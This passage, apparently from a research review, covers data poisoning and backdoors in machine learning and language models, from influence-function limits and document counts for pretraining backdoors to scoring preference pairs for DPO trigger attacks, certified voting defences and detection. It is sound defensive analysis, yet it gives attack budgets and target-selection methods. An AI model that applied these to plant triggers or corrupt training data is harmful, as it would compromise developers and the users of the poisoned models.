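2. To make $H$ invertible, analysts add a damping term, which has the effect of penalising large moves away from the trained parameters.
3. Developers often stop training early, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.
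4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the inverse of $H$.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every network except the logistic regressions, where all five were small. Bae and colleagues regard these three as differences in the question, not errors in the answer. They define the question that influence functions do answer as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

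$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The formula describes how the model would change if it were made to forget example $z$ while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to what they were.

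To test this, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples of handwritten digits, one at a time. These are the rank correlations between the influence estimates and three versions of the true effect.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
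| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The first column matters most for attacks that plant data before a model is trained, and the estimates in that column were no better than guessing. The PBRF may better match what happens when a company briefly adjusts an existing model on new cases, but the experiment didn't test that.

Later research has largely accepted the PBRF, rather than retraining, as the target that influence functions estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats its estimates for language models as approximations of the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges the estimated influence of groups of examples against it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the original form as performing poorly in practice. Because the PBRF differs from retraining, agreement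 with it is no evidence that a score predicts the effects of poisoning. Poisoning also usually involves many examples, and Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rises sharply as more examples are deleted.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Direct experiments avoid these approximations, but they require training models, which costs money. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many documents an attacker needs to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of every size trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so the largest trained on over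 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Additional models of the two smaller sizes trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random and trained each configuration three times.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. An attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed. So 250 is an upper bound on the minimum flip budget for this behaviour, but the failures at 100 don't give a lower bound.

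In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the mixture while continuing to train a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model was trained on. Packing many into the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate steps. Fine-tuning gave similar results. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

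These behaviours are narrow, and gibberish is among the easiest to detect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Their largest model is small by current standards. The experiments do not show how many documents an attacker would need to make an agent misuse a tool in a particular situation.

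**Counts and percentages.** If an attacker needs $k$ documents regardless of corpus size, the smallest harmful share of a corpus of $N$ documents is $k/N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. A breakdown point expressed as a percentage then reflects the size of the corpus rather than how well the model resists poisoning. The following figures use the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens. The last row assumes that the count stays at 250 for a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, which is far larger than any Souly and colleagues tested.

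| Clean corpus | 0.1% of the corpus, in documents | 250 documents, as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens | 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

A developer who measured a threshold of 0.0035% of the training data on the smallest model and applied it to the largest would expect an attacker to need about 5,400 documents, but the attacker needed at most 250. Earlier research on pretraining had assumed that attackers control a fixed 0.1% of the data, which made large models look safer than small ones.

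A percentage suits the median because every good observation counters a bad one. Clean documents may not counter a backdoor in this way if none of them contains the trigger, because the poisoned documents are then the only evidence of what should follow it. If the trigger were instead an ordinary phrase found in one clean document in a million, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain about 155 clean documents with the phrase to counter 250 poisoned ones. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens would contain about 6,500, and the attacker would probably need many more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data.

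### Predicting which cases are easy to poison

None of those experiments involved forecasting which attacks would succeed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, using only measurements on clean models. Their attacker wants the model to give one chosen photograph a particular wrong label. The attacker can make invisible changes to 1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, but can't alter any labels. On photographs of planes, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. They succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the 900 combinations of photograph and wrong label, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of the combinations.

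Their main score, *ergodic prediction accuracy* or EPA, is the share of correct answers the photograph receives during clean training:

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x) = y\}$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the model from training run $m$ after $n$ passes over the data, and $y$ is the correct label. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 passes. In each class, they then attacked the 50 photographs with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. Attacks on planes succeeded 47% of the time in the high-EPA group and 94% in the low-EPA group.

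Part of that difference could be spurious, because a photograph that the clean model usually gets wrong may end up with the attacker's label without any attack. But the score does more than identify such photographs. The difference remained in a second experiment, where Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of an existing network and kept only photographs that every clean model classified correctly. One attack method had a success rate of 50% in the high group and 95% in the low group, and another had rates of 1% and 28%.

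Comparing the two extremes also makes the score look better than it would be in ordinary use. For 200 random photographs from one class, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.51 for one attack method but only −0.14 for the other, corresponding to about 26% and 2% of the variation in success. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the score failed. In one test, attacks succeeded against 66% of the high group, 84% of the middle group and 25% of the low group. Xu and colleagues blame the small number of images per class, which made the training runs erratic.

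The results also depended on how much of the training data the attacker controlled. With 1%, attacks on dogs succeeded at least 96% of the time in both groups, so there was little difference between them to predict. With 0.1%, attacks succeeded 26% of the time in the high group and 66% in the low group.

An obvious baseline is the trained model's confidence in the correct label, which resembles the decision margin. In the one comparison that Xu and colleagues report, the photographs with slightly higher confidence were much easier to poison, with a success rate of 91% against 47%. This is weak evidence against the baseline, because they selected the easier group for confidence above 0.98, and average confidence was above 0.99 in both groups, which left too little variation for it to be a useful predictor.

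EPA gives the same score for every wrong label. To tell the labels apart, Xu and colleagues use the *poisoning distance*, the smallest single step in the parameters that produces the wrong answer:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, w - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the loss for the wrong label $y_p$, and $w$ contains the clean model's parameters. This distance is a decision margin measured in parameters instead of in the score. Computing it for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds, while attacks that train a model from scratch took up to 100 minutes. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong labels that were easiest and hardest to induce, and the distance ranked the two correctly in eight classes.

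They also calculate a lower bound on the share of poisoned data, which again gave the right order in eight classes. The bound is useful as a score but is not a certificate, because it applies to reaching one particular set of parameters. An attacker may find other parameters that give the same wrong answer with less data.

All of these scores are forecasts, because computing them requires no attack. But they rank the cases an attacker might target, and a developer can't use them to tell which training examples or sources to protect.

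### Predicting which datasets resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, compared whole datasets. Their attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible by adding examples equal in number to 3% of the clean data. The classifiers are linear, so each computes a weighted sum $w^{\top}x$ of the features and chooses a class by whether the sum is above or below a threshold.

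Three quantities describe each dataset along this sum. The *separation* is the distance between the averages of the two classes, and the *spread* is the standard deviation within them. The *size* is the range of sums that permitted poisoned examples can cover:

$$\mathrm{Size}_w(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} w^{\top}x - \min_{x \in \mathcal{C}} w^{\top}x$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ is the attacker's reach. Few other scores computed before an attack include the reach at all.

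The size also limits the possible damage. The poisoned classifier minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so its combined loss can't exceed that of the clean classifier on the same data. Each poisoned example costs the clean classifier at most $\ell(\mathrm{Size})$, where $\ell$ is the loss function. With poisoned data equal to a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean data, it follows that

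$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,\ell(\mathrm{Size}).$$

The bound covers every attack within the attacker's reach, though it may be loose. Suya and colleagues then ran the best known attacks on seven datasets. These are the results for support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier.

| Dataset | Error before attack | Increase under attack | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
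|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The increase has a rank correlation of −0.81 with separation divided by spread, −0.85 with separation divided by size, and −0.25 with the error before the attack. The dataset with the lowest error before the attack was the most vulnerable.

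These results cover only seven datasets, including three pairs of digits and two versions of the same emails. Suya and colleagues also calculated the scores only on test examples that the clean model got right. When they used all the test examples, the scores did not match the increase for the Adult dataset. Their choice is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, so the scores need a test on new datasets.

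In one of their own experiments, separation over size correctly predicted that a filter would help but badly overestimated how much. Removing extreme examples from the Enron data raised the score from 0.01 to 0.11, which is above the score for dogs and fish, where attacks added 7.9 points. Yet attacks on the filtered Enron data still added 25.6 points, perhaps because separation over spread had hardly changed.

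### Choosing which preferences to corrupt

Developers also train language models on preferences, which are pairs of responses to a prompt, labelled to show which one a person preferred. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) asked which pairs an attacker should corrupt when a developer uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs. The attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and swaps the labels, so the model learns to prefer harmful responses when the trigger is present.

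They first trained a model on the clean data, then gave each pair the score

$$s = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The ratios compare the trained model, $\pi_\theta$, with the model before preference training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\beta$ is a constant. A high score means the model has learned the preference firmly.

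Those pairs are useful to an attacker because swapping their labels greatly increases their weight in the DPO gradient. The gradient weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(-s)$, where $s$ is the pair's score and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a score of 3, $\sigma(-s)$ is 0.047. Swapping the labels changes the sign of $s$ and raises this factor to 0.953, about 20 times as much. The pairs that currently affect training least can therefore do the most harm after corruption, but ranking pairs by their current weight would put them last.

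From a dataset of 42,537 pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the highest-scoring ones with random ones. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data.

| Share of pairs corrupted | Random pairs | Highest-scoring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
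| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Corrupting the top-scoring 0.5% of pairs, about 212, did as much harm as corrupting a random 4%. At 0.1%, choosing pairs by score made no difference. A more elaborate method, which ranked pairs by how closely their gradients followed the average gradient, worked better than random choice but worse than the simple score.

This score helps to build the attack, but it can also help predict which pairs are unusually dangerous to corrupt. The experiment supports this use because Pathmanathan and colleagues calculated the score on a clean model and corrupted both groups in the same way. The score doesn't predict which models or prompts are vulnerable, and it is specific to the model used to calculate it. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

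The attack needed far more data without a trigger. Corrupting the best-chosen 25% of pairs had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%. The need for more data fits the idea that clean examples counter an attack on ordinary prompts but do little against a trigger that only the attacker uses.

### Certificates from separate models

A forecast can be wrong about the next attack, so a developer may want a proof instead. Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's voting method, works as follows.

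1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts, using only the example's own content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. The models vote on each new case.

Adding or deleting an example changes at most one vote, so the vote margin again gives a certified budget. Editing an example counts as two changes because the edited version may land in a different part. The results below show how many changes at least half of the test images provably withstand.

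| Dataset | Examples added or deleted | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The guarantee for labels is stronger because an attacker who can change only labels leaves the images trustworthy, so each model can learn from all of them, though it sees only the labels in its own part. The difference on CIFAR-10 shows how much the guarantee depends on correctly describing what the attacker can change. Nine examples are 0.018% of that dataset, far below the 1% that Xu and colleagues allowed, but their attacks targeted ordinary networks, so the two figures aren't lower and upper bounds on the flip budget of either system.

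The method also covers backdoors. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, the certificate shows that poisoned data didn't change the answer to a prompt containing the trigger, but it doesn't help if the trigger would also mislead a cleanly trained model.

At the scale of current language models, this defense would require each model to be much smaller. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting 11 trillion tokens among 501 models leaves about 22 billion each, enough for a model with 1.1 billion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The same corpus could train a single model with over 500 billion parameters. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee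 by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern, but it still relies on many models that each see only part of the data.

Fine-tuning is a more practical use. If the clothes shop trusts its base model and has 2,100 past cases, it could fine-tune 21 copies, each on a different 100 cases. A unanimous decision would withstand ten planted cases, and a vote of 15 to 6 would withstand four. For web data, a developer could put all of a website's documents in the same part. An attacker's website could then change only one vote, however many documents it contained.

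### The lethal dose conjecture

Better defences may not remove this trade-off. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a particular case right. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that, with $N$ training examples, no defence can ensure the right answer if more than $N/n$ of them are poisoned, up to a constant factor.

Partitioning shows why the ratio is plausible. A developer can split the data into $N/n$ parts and still leave each model enough to get the case right. If all the models vote correctly, an attacker must corrupt about half of them to change the decision, so the tolerated number is about half of $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence for such a learner.

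The conjecture is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, because it describes the best possible defence and they attacked models without one. Their attacks needed a constant number of documents, while $N/n$ grows with the dataset. More data can protect a developer who uses it to train more independent voters, but it need not help if the developer adds it to a single model's training.

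For the hardest tasks of current models, even the best defence might tolerate very little poisoning. Suppose that a correct answer requires a model trained on 1 trillion tokens and that the developer has 11 trillion, enough for 11 such models. A unanimous vote among them withstands five poisoned documents. If an easy question requires only 1 billion tokens, the same data would allow 11,000 voters. The conjecture thus also predicts that cases that are hard to learn are easy to poison, and Xu and colleagues mostly found this on CIFAR-10.

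In practice, $n$ is usually unknown. Suya and colleagues also say that the conjecture can be far too pessimistic when attackers can only add examples and want to raise the overall error rate, because it also covers attackers who delete or edit examples or target single cases.

### Tracing poisoned examples afterwards

After training data has been poisoned, an investigator can examine the actual examples instead of imagining the worst one. Koh and Liang swapped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking the emails one by one. Starting with the emails that had the greatest estimated influence on their own loss found the wrong labels faster than starting with those that had the highest loss or checking in random order.

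Influence can also explain a particular mistake. In a dataset of about 20,000 hospital patients, Koh and Liang removed most of the children who had not returned to hospital, leaving four children, of whom three had returned. The model then misclassified many children. For one of them, the influence scores showed that those four patients were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking children.

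The patients were easy to find because there were only four and the investigator had an error to start from. A backdoor causes no error until someone uses the trigger, and it can depend on many interchangeable documents. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, backdoors worked with either 250 or 500 documents, so each of the 500 could have a leave-one-out score near zero, like the two redundant help pages. Even if an investigator found and removed half of the 500, the remaining 250 would be enough for the backdoor to work.

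Other detection methods also missed poisoned preferences. Pathmanathan and colleagues could not separate the corrupted pairs from clean ones by their internal representations or by their gradients. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by score, but it failed against those chosen at random or by gradient. An attacker who expected that filter could switch to another way of choosing pairs, but would then need to poison more of them.

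Some attacks leave even less evidence in the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a method by Bouaziz and others that teaches a model a secret response to a prompt although neither appears in the training data, so searching the corpus for the harmful text would find nothing. Koh and Liang's edits to images were also invisible to the eye, but they changed the network's internal representation of the images far more than they changed the pixels, so a defender who examined those representations might still detect them.
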